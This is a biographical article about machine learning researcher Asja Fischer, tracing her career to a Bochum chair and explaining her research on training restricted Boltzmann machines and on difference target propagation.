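# Asja Fischer: from research on Boltzmann machines to a professorship in machine learning at Bochum

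## Who is Asja Fischer, and how did she reach her chair in Bochum?

Asja Fischer (born 1982) is a German machine learning researcher who holds the Chair for Machine Learning at Ruhr University Bochum in western Germany. She works on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind current chatbots and image generators. She is a fellow of the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre. In *Prof. Dr. Asja Fischer*, the institute lists her main interests as the theory of deep learning, generative models, and the overlap between machine learning and computer security. She is also a principal investigator at CASA, a large, publicly funded cyber security research group in Bochum.

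Her doctoral thesis and first papers dealt with the restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer model that learns the distribution of its training data. *Difference Target Propagation* (2015), which she wrote with Dong-Hyun Lee, Saizheng Zhang and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a different way to train neural networks. Ten years later it won the Test of Time Award at ECML PKDD, a major European machine learning conference, as Ruhr University Bochum reports in *Chair for Machine Learning*. In Bochum she has increasingly worked on security questions, such as how to recognise AI-generated images. *Asja Fischer*, an entry in a bibliographic database of computer science, lists at least 104 papers between 2010 and 2026. This slightly overstates her output, as it would for most people in the field, because the database often counts a preprint and the finished conference paper separately.

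### Neural networks, gradients and generative models

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. A network for sorting photographs takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each category, such as "cat" or "lorry". In "deep" learning, the network has many layers between input and output.

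Nobody sets the weights by hand, since a large network can have billions of them. Engineers start from random weights and define a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Then they compute the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

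w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.47. Training repeats this update over many small batches of examples. The standard way to compute all the slopes at once is backpropagation, which passes derivatives of the error backwards through the layers.

A generative model of photographs has to learn which arrangements of pixels are common, which are rare and which never occur, whereas a photo sorter only has to tell cats from lorries. Mathematically, the generative model learns a probability distribution p(x) over possible data x, and its users can draw new samples from that distribution, such as a picture of a cat that never existed. One common way to train such a model is maximum likelihood. Engineers adjust the weights to make the real training examples as probable as possible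 under the model, again by following a gradient, this time uphill. For some models, calculating that gradient exactly takes too much computation. Fischer's thesis, *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2014), is about one such model and the errors that result from approximating the gradient.

### From biology to a doctorate in Copenhagen

Fischer came to computer science by way of biology. Fischer, in *Prof. Dr. Asja Fischer*, her faculty page, lists studies in biology, bioinformatics, mathematics and cognitive science at Bochum, the Universidade de Lisboa and the University of Osnabrück. The Horst Görtz Institute, Bochum's research institute for IT security, put these in order when it announced her arrival in 2018: biology in Bochum in 2005, bioinformatics in Lisbon, then cognitive science and mathematics at Osnabrück and Bochum, with a Master of Science in 2009. (The wording leaves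 it unclear whether 2005 was the year she began biology or the year she stopped.)

Fischer's description of her research still reflects some of this mixture. She writes that her broad ambition is to understand the "fundamental computational principles of learning that characterize intelligence". The topics she lists include biologically plausible deep learning, meaning learning methods that a real brain could conceivably use.

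From 2010 to 2015 Fischer worked for both the Institute for Neural Computation (Institut für Neuroinformatik) in Bochum and the Department of Computer Science at the University of Copenhagen. This was probably because her supervisor, Christian Igel, moved from Bochum to Copenhagen. According to his Copenhagen staff profile, he had been a junior professor at the Bochum institute since 2002 and became a professor in Copenhagen in October 2010. If Fischer began her doctorate with him in Bochum that year, she could easily have ended up with posts at both institutions. This explanation is inferred from the dates, but it fits the affiliations on their joint tutorial, *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, where Fischer listed both institutions and Igel listed only Copenhagen.

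She defended the thesis on 25 August 2014. Igel is the only supervisor listed for her in *PhD students*, the University of Copenhagen computer science department's list of past doctorates. The department published the 212-page thesis.

Fischer almost certainly earned her PhD in Copenhagen, although the Horst Görtz Institute's *Podcast Episode*, a notice for a programme on cryptography and AI, lists the University of Potsdam. Both Fischer and the Lamarr Institute name Copenhagen, and the university there has the doctorate's date, supervisor and title on file. Potsdam does not appear in Fischer's own account of her studies and jobs. An editor may have mixed up two biographies, though this is a guess.

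### Montreal and Bonn

After her doctorate, Fischer became a postdoctoral researcher at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), in the group of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning. She worked there on how neural networks learn, and Mila still lists her among its alumni. She then moved to the University of Bonn, to a post in what the Horst Görtz Institute calls "Smart Data Analysis".

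Neither Fischer nor the institute gives separate dates for the two jobs, but both must fall between her defence in August 2014 and her start in Bochum in April 2018. Her earlier employment in Bochum and Copenhagen continued into 2015, so the two jobs together probably lasted about three years, perhaps a little more.

Her title in Bonn, *akademische Rätin* (masculine *akademischer Rat*), has no good English equivalent. It is a civil-service rank for academics who teach and do research without being professors, and it can be permanent or temporary. Ruhr University Bochum's *Floer Fellow in Probability*, an advertisement for a temporary post of this kind in mathematics, offers full-time work for three years, with another three to follow. Fischer does not specify whether her post was permanent or temporary, but she left well before six years were up.

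Fischer translates the title as "assistant professor". She uses the same term for her first post in Bochum, which had a different legal status in Germany. An American reader will take an assistant professor to be someone on trial for a permanent professorship. The closest German equivalent is the junior professorship, which she took next.

### Junior professor, then head of a chair

German universities pay professors on three grades, W1 to W3. Germany introduced W1, the junior professorship, in 2002 so that younger researchers could lead a group and teach independently without first completing a Habilitation, the further qualification after the doctorate that universities had traditionally expected. W2 and W3 posts are normally permanent, and correspond to associate and full professorships in the Horst Görtz Institute's *Open positions associate and full professorships in computer science*.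 A chair, or Lehrstuhl, is a professorship with its own staff and budget, usually at W3.

A junior professorship is a fixed-term post, but some come with a tenure track. Bochum advertised one of these in forensic linguistics in November 2018, and the holder would receive permanent tenure after a successful evaluation, according to LINGUIST List's *29.4678, Jobs*. Without a tenure track, a junior professor has to win another post before the contract ends. The Horst Görtz Institute did not mention whether Fischer's post had one.

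Fischer started on 1 April 2018 as junior professor for machine learning, one of three appointments the Horst Görtz Institute made that spring. The other two, Sascha Fahl and Martina Angela Sasse, arrived as heads of chairs and study the human side of security, such as how users and software developers cope with protective technology. Fischer, by contrast, came from machine learning and had until then done little work related to security.

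She was a junior professor only briefly, but the published dates for her next post conflict. The Horst Görtz Institute's *Asja Fischer Becomes New Lamarr Fellow* dates her professorship in machine learning to 2018. The university's page for the chair gives 2019 as its founding year, and the Lamarr Institute also lists her as head of the chair since 2019.

The two dates are compatible because Fischer became a junior professor in 2018 and head of the chair in 2019. Her CV supports this, as she writes that she was an assistant professor in Bochum before becoming a professor there. The two posts are easy to confuse because Germans commonly address junior professors as "Professor" too. In its 2018 announcement, the institute called her "Prof. Dr." in the same sentence that introduced her as a junior professor. The better-supported date for the chair is therefore 2019.

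The 2018 date in the later notice probably came from *KI-Spitzenforschung „made in NRW“* (MKW NRW, 2024), a March 2024 press release from North Rhine-Westphalia's science ministry about her Lamarr fellowship. The institute's English text follows the German release so closely, including the quotation from Fischer, that someone in Bochum most likely translated it and kept the date.

In the winter semester of 2019/20, the University of Cologne offered Fischer a W2 professorship in computer science with a tenure track to W3. The offer was a formal "call" (Ruf), which a candidate in Germany can accept, decline or use to negotiate. Cologne's *Calls WiSe19/20* lists her under offers but not acceptances, and she stayed in Bochum. No one involved has publicly linked the call to her promotion there. German universities often improve a professor's terms to counter a rival offer, but her chair may well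 have come before the call.

### From mathematics to computer science

The chair originally belonged to the Faculty of Mathematics. Fischer's older page, also titled *Prof. Dr. Asja Fischer*, lists that faculty's address and, judging by its news items, dates from around 2019. Bochum had no computer science faculty at the time. Its computer scientists were split between mathematics and electrical engineering, and a joint centre had coordinated them since 2018.

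That changed on 1 October 2021, when the Faculty of Computer Science officially began work. It was the university's first new faculty since 1985, with the cryptographer Alexander May as founding dean. Ruhr University Bochum announced in *This is a crucial moment* (2021) that the computer science chairs from both older faculties would move into it, giving it 22 professorships and more than 1,800 students at the start. The announcement does not name Fischer's chair, but it covers the computer science chairs in mathematics as a group, so hers presumably moved on that date too.

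The change seems to have made little practical difference. Fischer's pages from before and after it list the same office and telephone number, although the chair has since moved to another building. The reorganisation also brought in the previously independent Institute for Neural Computation. Fischer had worked on her doctorate there, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Prof. Dr. Asja Fischer* lists her among its alumni. Her chair is now formally associated with the institute.

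### Conference work and ELLIS

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, which select papers by peer review, as journals do in other sciences. Running that selection takes a lot of unpaid work, and being asked to do it is a fair sign of colleagues' trust. Fischer took on this kind of work in her first year in Bochum. In April 2018, the month she started, she organised a workshop on deep learning theory at the DALI meeting, and in September she organised another on Boltzmann machines. She was an area chair for the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and one of two workshop chairs for ICLR 2020.

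According to the Lamarr Institute, Fischer is frequently an area chair for ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the three most prominent conferences in the field. An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of submissions and recommends which to accept. These conferences now need many area chairs, so the role is better evidence that she is an established reviewer than that she is a rare talent. Her role as programme chair of ECML PKDD in 2022 is more significant, because programme chairs are a small group responsible for the whole selection.

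Since 2019 she has also belonged to ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network that links machine learning researchers across Europe through shared research programmes. She is in the programme on the theory, algorithms and computations of modern learning systems. On her older page Fischer called herself a "fellow" of the programme, while the Lamarr Institute lists her as a "scholar", a separate ELLIS rank for people earlier in their careers. "Scholar" is more plausible because she had just moved from a junior professorship to a chair, and she may have used "fellow" loosely.

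## What did her doctoral work show about training restricted Boltzmann machines?

Fischer's doctoral work showed that a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) trained in the usual way can improve at first and then get steadily worse, with no easy way for the person training it to notice. The cause is an approximation in the gradient, whose error tends to grow with the weights. Fischer and her supervisor, Christian Igel, measured the effect on problems small enough to check exactly. They also proved a limit on the size of the error and tried several remedies.

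Around 2010, this mattered even to researchers who weren't interested in RBMs themselves. They built "deep belief networks" by stacking RBMs, so that the hidden units of one became the input of the next. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for an ordinary neural network, which they finished training with labelled examples. The first stage, called pretraining, was one of the few known ways to get a network with many layers to learn well.

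### The model

An RBM has two layers of units, and each unit is either 0 or 1. The visible units hold the data, for example one unit per pixel of a black-and-white image, while the hidden units capture dependencies between the pixels. Every visible unit has a link to every hidden unit, and there are no links within a layer. Each combination of visible states v and hidden states h has an energy:

E(v,h) = − Σ w_ij h_i v_j − Σ b_j v_j − Σ c_i h_i

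Here w_ij is the weight between hidden unit i and visible unit j. The biases b_j and c_i raise or lower a single unit's chance of being 1. Combinations with low energy are probable:

p(v,h) = e^(−E(v,h)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The smallest possible RBM has one visible unit and one hidden unit. Suppose the weight between them is 1 and both biases are zero. Three of the four combinations then have energy 0, and the one with both units on has energy −1. So Z is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2.718 = 5.718, and both units are on together with probability 2.718/5.718, or about 0.475.

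### Two averages, one of them out of reach

Training should make the real examples as probable as possible. The logarithm of an example's probability has two parts: one depends on the energy of that example, and the other is −ln Z, which depends on the energy of everything. Training can therefore lower the energy of the example or raise the energy of its competitors. The slope of each part turns out to be an average, and for a weight the gradient is the difference between them:

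∂ ln p(v)/∂w_ij = ⟨v_j h_i⟩_data − ⟨v_j h_i⟩_model

The first average is how often the two units are on together when the visible layer holds a training example. The second is how often they are on together in data that the model generates. If the two averages are equal, the weight is already right. In the two-unit RBM, with training data in which the visible unit is always on, the gradient is 0.731 − 0.475 = 0.256, so the weight should increase.

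The first average is easy to compute because, with the visible layer fixed, the hidden units are independent of each other and a short formula gives each one's probability of being on. The second average covers everything the model could produce. Even with the best shortcuts, the number of terms doubles with every unit added to the smaller layer. Sixteen units give 65,536 terms, which is easy to compute, but 500 units give about 10^150.

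The alternative is to draw samples with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws the hidden layer at random given the visible one, then the visible layer given the hidden one. After enough rounds, the samples are as good as draws from the model itself, but this can take a very long time, and training needs fresh samples at every update.

### Contrastive divergence

Geoffrey Hinton's answer, published in 2002, was to stop early. Contrastive divergence with k steps (CD-k) works like this:

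1. Set the visible units to a training example, v(0).
2. Sample every hidden unit, given the visible units.
3. Sample every visible unit, given the hidden units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run k times, which gives v(k).
5. Change each weight in proportion to p(h_i = 1 | v(0)) · v_j(0) − p(h_i = 1 | v(k)) · v_j(k).

Usually k is 1. The chain starts at a training example and has little time to move away from it, so the estimate is biased, which means that averaging over many repetitions does not remove the error. In the two-unit RBM, the average CD-1 update is 0.242, while the true gradient is 0.256.

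The size of this error depends on how quickly the chain moves, which depends on the weights. A unit with a total input of 1 is on 73% of the time, so it still switches fairly often. With an input of 10, it is on 99.995% of the time and hardly ever switches. Weights start small and grow during training, so an approximation that is good at the start can be poor later. The early literature mostly treated the error as harmless. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005), in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, found the bias to be "typically very small".

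### Training that makes the model worse

Fischer and Igel first reported in 2009 that this could do serious damage. They studied it in more detail in *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms* (2010), where they tested CD and two refinements of it. Persistent CD keeps its chains running from one update to the next instead of restarting them at the data. Fast persistent CD adds a second set of rapidly changing weights, used only to keep the sampling moving.

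They used artificial data sets for which a computer can calculate the exact likelihood. "Bars and stripes" consists of 4 × 4 squares in which either every row or every column has a single colour. Each pattern in the "labelled shifter" contains eight random bits, a copy of them shifted one place left, one place right or not at all, and three bits that mark which shift was used. There are 768 such patterns, each 19 bits long.

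The log-likelihood of a data set is the sum of the logarithms of its examples' probabilities, so it is negative, and higher is better. For the 32 training squares of bars and stripes, a model that treats all images as equally likely scores about −355, and a perfect model would score about −108. (Fischer and Igel give the perfect score as −102.59, which counts the all-black and all-white squares once each, although both occur twice among the 32.) In a demonstration from their later tutorial, *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, an RBM scored −356 after one update, −211 after 1,500 and −155 after 4,000. By then it could complete a square from its first column in a few sampling steps.

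Training can also make the model worse. The tutorial shows training curves for an RBM with 16 visible and 16 hidden units, with k between 1 and 100 and 25 runs for each setting. When k is too small, the log-likelihood rises to a peak, then falls steadily for the rest of the run. A larger k gives a higher peak and a gentler decline. In the 2010 experiments, the two persistent methods failed in the same way, and the problem was worst when the data were hard for an RBM to learn.

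In practice nobody would see the likelihood fall, because it is infeasible to compute for a realistically large RBM. Engineers had been watching the reconstruction error instead, which is the difference between a training example and the RBM's reconstruction of it after a step of sampling. Fischer and Igel found that this error did not rise when the likelihood fell. This makes sense, because a sampling chain that has almost stopped moving will reproduce its starting point very well.

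Weight decay, a small constant pull of all weights towards zero, can prevent the decline, but only at the right strength. On the bars and stripes data, a strength of 0.0005 worked. A tenth of that was too weak to prevent the decline, and 0.05 was too strong for the RBM to learn much. Choosing the strength without access to the likelihood is largely guesswork.

Yoshua Bengio and Olivier Delalleau had found that CD mostly gets the sign of each slope right, even when the size is wrong. Fischer and Igel (2011), in *Training RBMs Based on the Signs of the CD Approximation*, therefore combined CD with Rprop, an algorithm that uses only the sign of each slope. This worked on the two easiest of four data sets once they had set a minimum step size. On the other two, bars-and-stripes and the shifter, the likelihood still fell before the RBM had learned a good model. Rprop learned all four data sets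 within a few iterations when given the exact slopes, so CD's approximation was the cause of the failures.

Other researchers were finding similar problems. Schulz, Müller and Behnke (2010) studied the same rise and fall in *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning*. In *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) proved that the CD-1 update is not the gradient of any function and constructed a case in which it cycles forever.

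The likelihood can also fall on problems larger than 16-pixel images. In *Population-Contrastive-Divergence*, Krause, Igel and Fischer (2015) later observed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 500 hidden units and with both CD-1 and CD-10. With only 16 hidden units, the likelihood did not fall on the same digits.

### A bound on the bias

How large can the error get? Fischer and Igel (2011), in *Bounding the bias of contrastive divergence learning*, proved that for any weight or bias, averaged over the training data,

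|error of CD-k| ≤ ½ |q − p| · (1 − e^(−(m+n)D))^k

The first factor measures how far the model's distribution p is from the training data's distribution q. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the second factor, m and n are the numbers of visible and hidden units, and D measures the size of the parameters. Each unit has two sums, its bias plus its positive weights and its bias plus its negative weights. D is the largest absolute value of these sums across all units.

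For the two-unit RBM, m + n is 2 and D is 1, so the second factor is about 0.86 at k = 1 and 0.23 at k = 10. If the visible unit is always on in the data, the first factor is 0.35 and the bound on the CD-1 error is 0.30. The actual error is 0.014, less than a twentieth of the bound.

The bound quickly becomes much looser with more units. For 32 units, as in the bars-and-stripes experiments, and D still equal to 1, the second factor differs from 1 by about one part in 10^14. Halving that factor would take some 55 trillion sampling steps, so the formula can't be used to choose k. In a trained RBM, where each unit has 16 weights, D could easily exceed 1, which would loosen the bound further.

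The new bound still improves on the one Bengio and Delalleau had proved. In their 2010 chapter in *Machine Learning Reports*, Fischer and Igel point out that the older bound approaches the number of possible visible states, which is 65,536 for 16 pixels, although the error can never exceed 1. The new bound also takes into account the distance between the model and the data, so the bias must be small when the model already fits the training data closely, even if the chain barely moves. That makes sense for a method that starts its chains at the data, but it helps little with real images. MNIST's 60,000 training digits are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and any model that also allows for digits outside the training set will be far from the training data by this measure.

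The bound is also only an upper limit. It is consistent with the bias growing as the weights grow, but even when the limit is large, the bias may be small. The evidence that CD goes wrong comes from the experiments.

### Faster sampling and other results

Parallel tempering can speed up a chain that moves too slowly. It runs several copies of the RBM at different "temperatures". Energy differences matter less in the hotter copies, so their chains move more freely, and neighbouring copies occasionally swap states. These swaps let the coldest copy, which is the actual model, reach states it would rarely reach alone. On bars and stripes, four copies gave models about as good as CD-10 with less computation, and with enough copies the decline seemed to disappear. Fischer's thesis, *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, adds a bound on how fast parallel tempering approaches the right distribution.

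Another remedy changes the sampling step. Suppose a unit should be on 60% of the time, given the other units, and is currently on. Gibbs sampling turns it off with probability 0.4. The flip-the-state operator, which Fischer developed for RBMs with Kai Brügge and Igel, always proposes the opposite state and accepts it with probability 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the unit is off, the operator always turns it on. In the long run the unit is still on 60% of the time, but it switches more often, so the chain moves faster.

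The thesis also covers centred RBMs, which subtract an offset, typically an average value, from each unit. An ordinary RBM learns the MNIST digits better than the same digits with black and white reversed, although both versions contain the same information. Centring makes training much less sensitive to this reversal. *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2013), which Fischer co-wrote, extends the idea to networks with more layers.

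An RBM with real-valued visible units and binary hidden units can model only a fairly narrow set of distributions. In 2013, Oswin Krause, Fischer, Tobias Glasmachers and Igel proved that adding a second layer of binary hidden units, which makes the model a deep belief network, lets it approximate any strictly positive density on a bounded, closed region as closely as one likes. The proof does not show that training would find the right weights, and the results on CD give little reason to expect that it would.

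### The tutorial

The most widely read work from the doctorate is probably Fischer and Igel's tutorial on RBMs. It began as a 2012 conference paper, *An Introduction to Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, and a longer version appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2014. The tutorial starts with the general theory of probabilistic models on graphs, derives the RBM as a special case, and then explains the training methods and their failures. Readers can rerun the experiments with Shark, an open-source library that Igel helped write.

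The University of Copenhagen's page for the tutorial lists 286 citations in the Scopus database, where the paper on the bound has 34. People often cite tutorials for definitions, so the tutorial's higher count reflects the usefulness of its explanation more than the influence of the theorems.

Igel was Fischer's adviser and co-authored nearly all this work, so their contributions are hard to separate from the outside. But Fischer is the first author of the main papers on CD and of the tutorial.

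### Does a consistent estimator help?

Fischer returned to the problem after her doctorate, while in Montreal. An estimator is consistent if its error vanishes as the number of samples grows. CD with a fixed k is not consistent, because more samples make its estimate more precise but do not remove its bias. Krause and colleagues fixed this with population contrastive divergence (pop-CD), which runs the same short chains but gives more weight to samples that are more probable under the model than under the last sampling step. The extra computation is negligible.

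They compared both methods with a near-exact gradient from long runs of parallel tempering. These are the results for k = 1, with bias as a squared error and both quantities divided by the number of parameters:

| Data and hidden units | Bias, CD | Bias, pop-CD | Variance, CD | Variance, pop-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars and stripes, 16 | 0.0243 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| MNIST, 16 | 0.0146 | 0.0007 | 0.00014 | 0.0038 |
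| Letters, 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0134 | 0.00008 | 0.0115 |
| MNIST, 500 | 0.0076 | 0.0097 | 0.00003 | 0.0058 |

For small RBMs, the new method was much better than CD. Its bias on bars and stripes was over 150 times smaller, and the likelihood did not fall where it did with CD. For large RBMs, even its bias was worse, because the weights rely on an estimate of Z from the same few hundred samples, and that estimate is poor in a large model. Its variance was also almost 200 times higher on the largest problem, which forces smaller and slower updates. Krause and colleagues concluded that CD should still be used for RBMs with many hidden units. The final version appeared in *Pattern Recognition Letters* in 2018, according to *Publications by Christian Igel*.

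### What became of RBMs

By then deep learning researchers had largely stopped using RBMs for pretraining. RBMs had been useful because deep networks were hard to train directly, but in the early 2010s direct training became much easier. Researchers found better ways to set the random starting weights and types of unit that let gradients pass more easily, and they had larger labelled data sets and faster graphics processors. Backpropagation then worked well enough without pretraining that a separate stage with its own unreliable training method was no longer worth the trouble.

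RBMs also lost ground as image generators. In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) note that generative adversarial networks, a rival type of model, had become more common, partly because they produce an image without a long sampling run of unknown length.

Their own experiments both extend and complicate Fischer and Igel's diagnosis. They trained an RBM on MNIST with CD-10 and then sampled from it, starting from random noise. Its log-likelihood was quite high, but it produced no recognisable digits, even after 100,000 steps. Another RBM, whose chains had also started from noise during training, had a poor log-likelihood but produced recognisable digits after ten steps. Fischer and Igel had used the likelihood to judge whether training was working. A falling likelihood is still a bad sign, but a high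 one does not guarantee that the model can generate anything recognisable.

Physicists are now among the main users of RBMs, partly because RBMs resemble models they already know and have weights that are comparatively easy to interpret. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) still teaches CD step by step, and *Sample-based training of quantum generative models* (2025) calls it the primary heuristic for training RBMs. Other recent work, such as *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025), studies the networks themselves.

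Researchers also still study the problem of short chains, which is the subject of *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026). *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) tests a Boltzmann machine without hidden layers, trained with persistent CD. The strongest pattern in the learned weights reached 1.67 instead of the correct 1.32 when sampling was slow, but was almost exactly right when sampling was fast. In *Machine Learning Topological Order from Defect Partition Functions* (2026), a physics paper that uses an RBM trained with persistent CD, the researchers still monitor the reconstruction error, among other quantities, sixteen years after Fischer and Igel found that it can fail to show the decline.

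## What did she work on in Montreal and Bonn?

Fischer's best-known work in Montreal was on how a network with many layers could learn without backpropagation, which a brain probably cannot carry out. In Bonn she worked on software that answers questions from large databases of facts. She also kept working with researchers in Montreal on what happens inside a neural network during ordinary training. Her papers list her affiliation as Montreal in October 2015 and Bonn in June 2017, so she moved between those dates.

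### Learning without backpropagation

If a network mistakes a cat for a lorry, the error may come partly from weights many layers away from the output. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed, but a brain would have trouble passing derivatives backwards. Synapses, the connections between neurons, carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with exactly the same strengths as the first. The backward signals would also have to reflect the precise derivative of every neuron's response. And real neurons communicate in spikes, which are all-or-nothing pulses.

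In *Difference Target Propagation* (preprint December 2014, conference paper 2015), Lee, Zhang, Fischer and a fourth author listed six objections of this kind and designed a method that avoids four of them. They did not explain how a brain would switch between forward and backward phases at the right moments, or where it would get the correct answers.

They also had an engineering motive, since hardware whose units exchange only single bits could save energy. But if a unit can only be on or off, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on its output. Almost every derivative is therefore zero, which leaves backpropagation without a gradient to pass back.

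Their alternative gives each layer a target, meaning the values it should have produced, instead of a derivative. Yann LeCun had proposed this in the 1980s. In 2014 Bengio suggested computing the targets with a learned approximate inverse of each layer, a function g that takes the layer's output and estimates its input. One round of training with the 2015 method goes like this:

1. Run an example through the network and record the output h(i) of every layer i.
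2. Set the target for the last hidden layer by moving its output slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Work backwards, computing the target for each earlier layer: target(i−1) = h(i−1) + g(target(i)) − g(h(i)).
4. Improve each g by adding noise to a layer's input, running it through the layer and training g to recover the noisy input.
5. Change each hidden layer's weights so that its output moves towards its target. The output layer learns from the ordinary loss.

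Step 5 still uses derivatives, but only within a single layer. Step 2 passes one derivative back through the output layer, so a little backpropagation remains.

The rule in step 3 is new. Suppose a layer with a single unit doubles its input of 3 to 6, but the target is 5. The exact inverse would halve the target to give the correct input, 2.5, but g is approximate and multiplies by 0.4. Plain target propagation applies g to the target and gets 2.0, which the layer would turn into 4, as far from the target as the original output. The difference rule applies g to the output as well, which gives 2.4, and adds the difference between the two results to the original input. The new input is 3 + 2.0 − 2.4 = 2.6, which the layer would turn into 5.2.

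The correction is even more useful when the output is already right. With a target of 6, plain target propagation would give the layer below a target of 2.4, although its current value of 3 is correct. Training would then keep changing weights that should stay as they are. Under the difference rule, the two g terms cancel, so the target stays at 3.

The inverse doesn't have to be very accurate. In this example, any multiplier between 0 and 1 gives a target that brings the output closer to 5. Lee and colleagues proved a general version of this for small differences between output and target. They also proved that if every inverse is exact, a small enough update always lowers the loss. But most networks don't have exact inverses. For example, the first layer of one of their networks reduced 3,072 numbers to 1,000, which loses information.

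### How well did it work?

They tested the method on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Most of the networks used tanh units, which have a smooth, S-shaped response. One used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

| Data and network | Test error, difference target propagation | Test error, backpropagation |
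|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 hidden layers, tanh | 1.94% | 1.86% |
| MNIST, 7 hidden layers, ReLU | 3.15% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 hidden layers, tanh | 49.29% | 46.28% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers, random on/off units | 1.54% | 1.71% |

On MNIST with tanh units, the two methods differed by eight misclassified digits out of 10,000. With ReLUs, which usually suit backpropagation better, the new method made almost twice as many errors as backpropagation. Both methods did badly on CIFAR-10. An earlier network with one hidden layer, trained with backpropagation, had an error of 50.22%, and a network with two more layers, trained with the new method, improved on that by less than one percentage point.

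The method did best where ordinary backpropagation fails. In the last row of the table, each hidden unit is on or off at random, as in an RBM. Backpropagation works there only with a workaround that ignores the derivative of the random step. The method's result of 1.54% was the best that Lee and colleagues knew of for such a network. In another test, the first hidden layer could send only bits to the second. The method's training error fell almost to zero, while backpropagation with the same workaround still made some errors. The results are encouraging, but MNIST is an easy task.

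### Critics and repairs

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found that variants of target propagation did well on MNIST but much worse than backpropagation on the harder CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the latter a far larger collection of photographs.

Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*. They proved that when every layer has an exact inverse, target propagation computes its targets by a form of Gauss-Newton optimisation, an old method for fitting models to data. In the example of the doubling layer, the output is 1 too high. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the layer's slope of 2 and passes back 2, while Gauss-Newton divides it by the slope and gets 0.5, which is how far the input has to fall.

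When a layer has no exact inverse, the closest substitute is a "pseudo-inverse", which finds the smallest change in the layer's input that brings its output as near as possible to the target. Difference target propagation trains each g on its own layer, which doesn't guarantee that g behaves like a pseudo-inverse. Even if it did, chaining the pseudo-inverses of single layers does not generally give the pseudo-inverse of the whole chain. As a result, many weight changes do little to move the network's output towards its target.

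Meulemans and colleagues therefore trained the feedback on the whole path from a hidden layer to the output. They added noise to the hidden layer and trained the feedback to recover the noisy values from the resulting output. They also tried direct feedback connections from the output to every hidden layer. The best published accuracy for this family of methods on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.53% to 76.01%, although the networks differed.

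In *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (2022), Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues, including Bengio, objected that the direct connections made the method less biologically plausible and that its updates matched the gradient only loosely. Instead of training each layer's feedback to invert the layer, they trained it to multiply by the slopes that backpropagation would use. For the doubling layer, g would learn to multiply by 2 instead of 0.5.

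This worked much better. A six-layer network reached 89.38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.07% using backpropagation. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the right category was among the network's top five guesses 60.54% of the time, compared with 61.25% using backpropagation, though this comparison rests on a single run. Training is slower because the feedback needs several updates for every batch of examples.

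These results are good evidence that separate feedback connections can learn to do what backpropagation does. They are weaker evidence for the original idea, since the method scaled only after its designers made it imitate backpropagation. The method has probably also lost its advantage with on/off units, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. *Multiplicative learning from observation-prediction ratios* (2025) notes that the 2015 version does not generally reproduce backpropagation's gradients and still lacks broad guarantees of convergence.

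### The Test of Time Award

The paper won a Test of Time Award from ECML PKDD, which had published it. In *Test of Time Award for Asja Fischer*, a notice from the Bochum computer science faculty, Ahrens (2025) writes that the award honours the paper's "noticeable and lasting impact" on research into training neural networks. That seems fair, given how much later work tried to explain or repair the method. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, also calls the method's introduction a "significant advancement".

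The award recognises influence on research. It does not mean that brains learn this way, and backpropagation remains the standard method. The notice also credits the four researchers with introducing target propagation, but they credited LeCun. They contributed the difference correction and the evidence that it made the method work.

### Backpropagation as a network settling down

Fischer and Bengio also explored whether a brain could produce backpropagation's gradients as a by-product of its normal activity. In *Early Inference in Energy-Based Models Approximates Back-Propagation* (Bengio and Fischer, 2015), they studied a network that, like a Boltzmann machine, assigns an energy to each of its states, but has continuous units. With the input fixed, the network settles into a low-energy state. A nudge then moves the output units slightly towards the correct answer, and the disturbance spreads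 backwards through the layers. They showed that the hidden units' first small movements are proportional to the gradients that backpropagation would compute.

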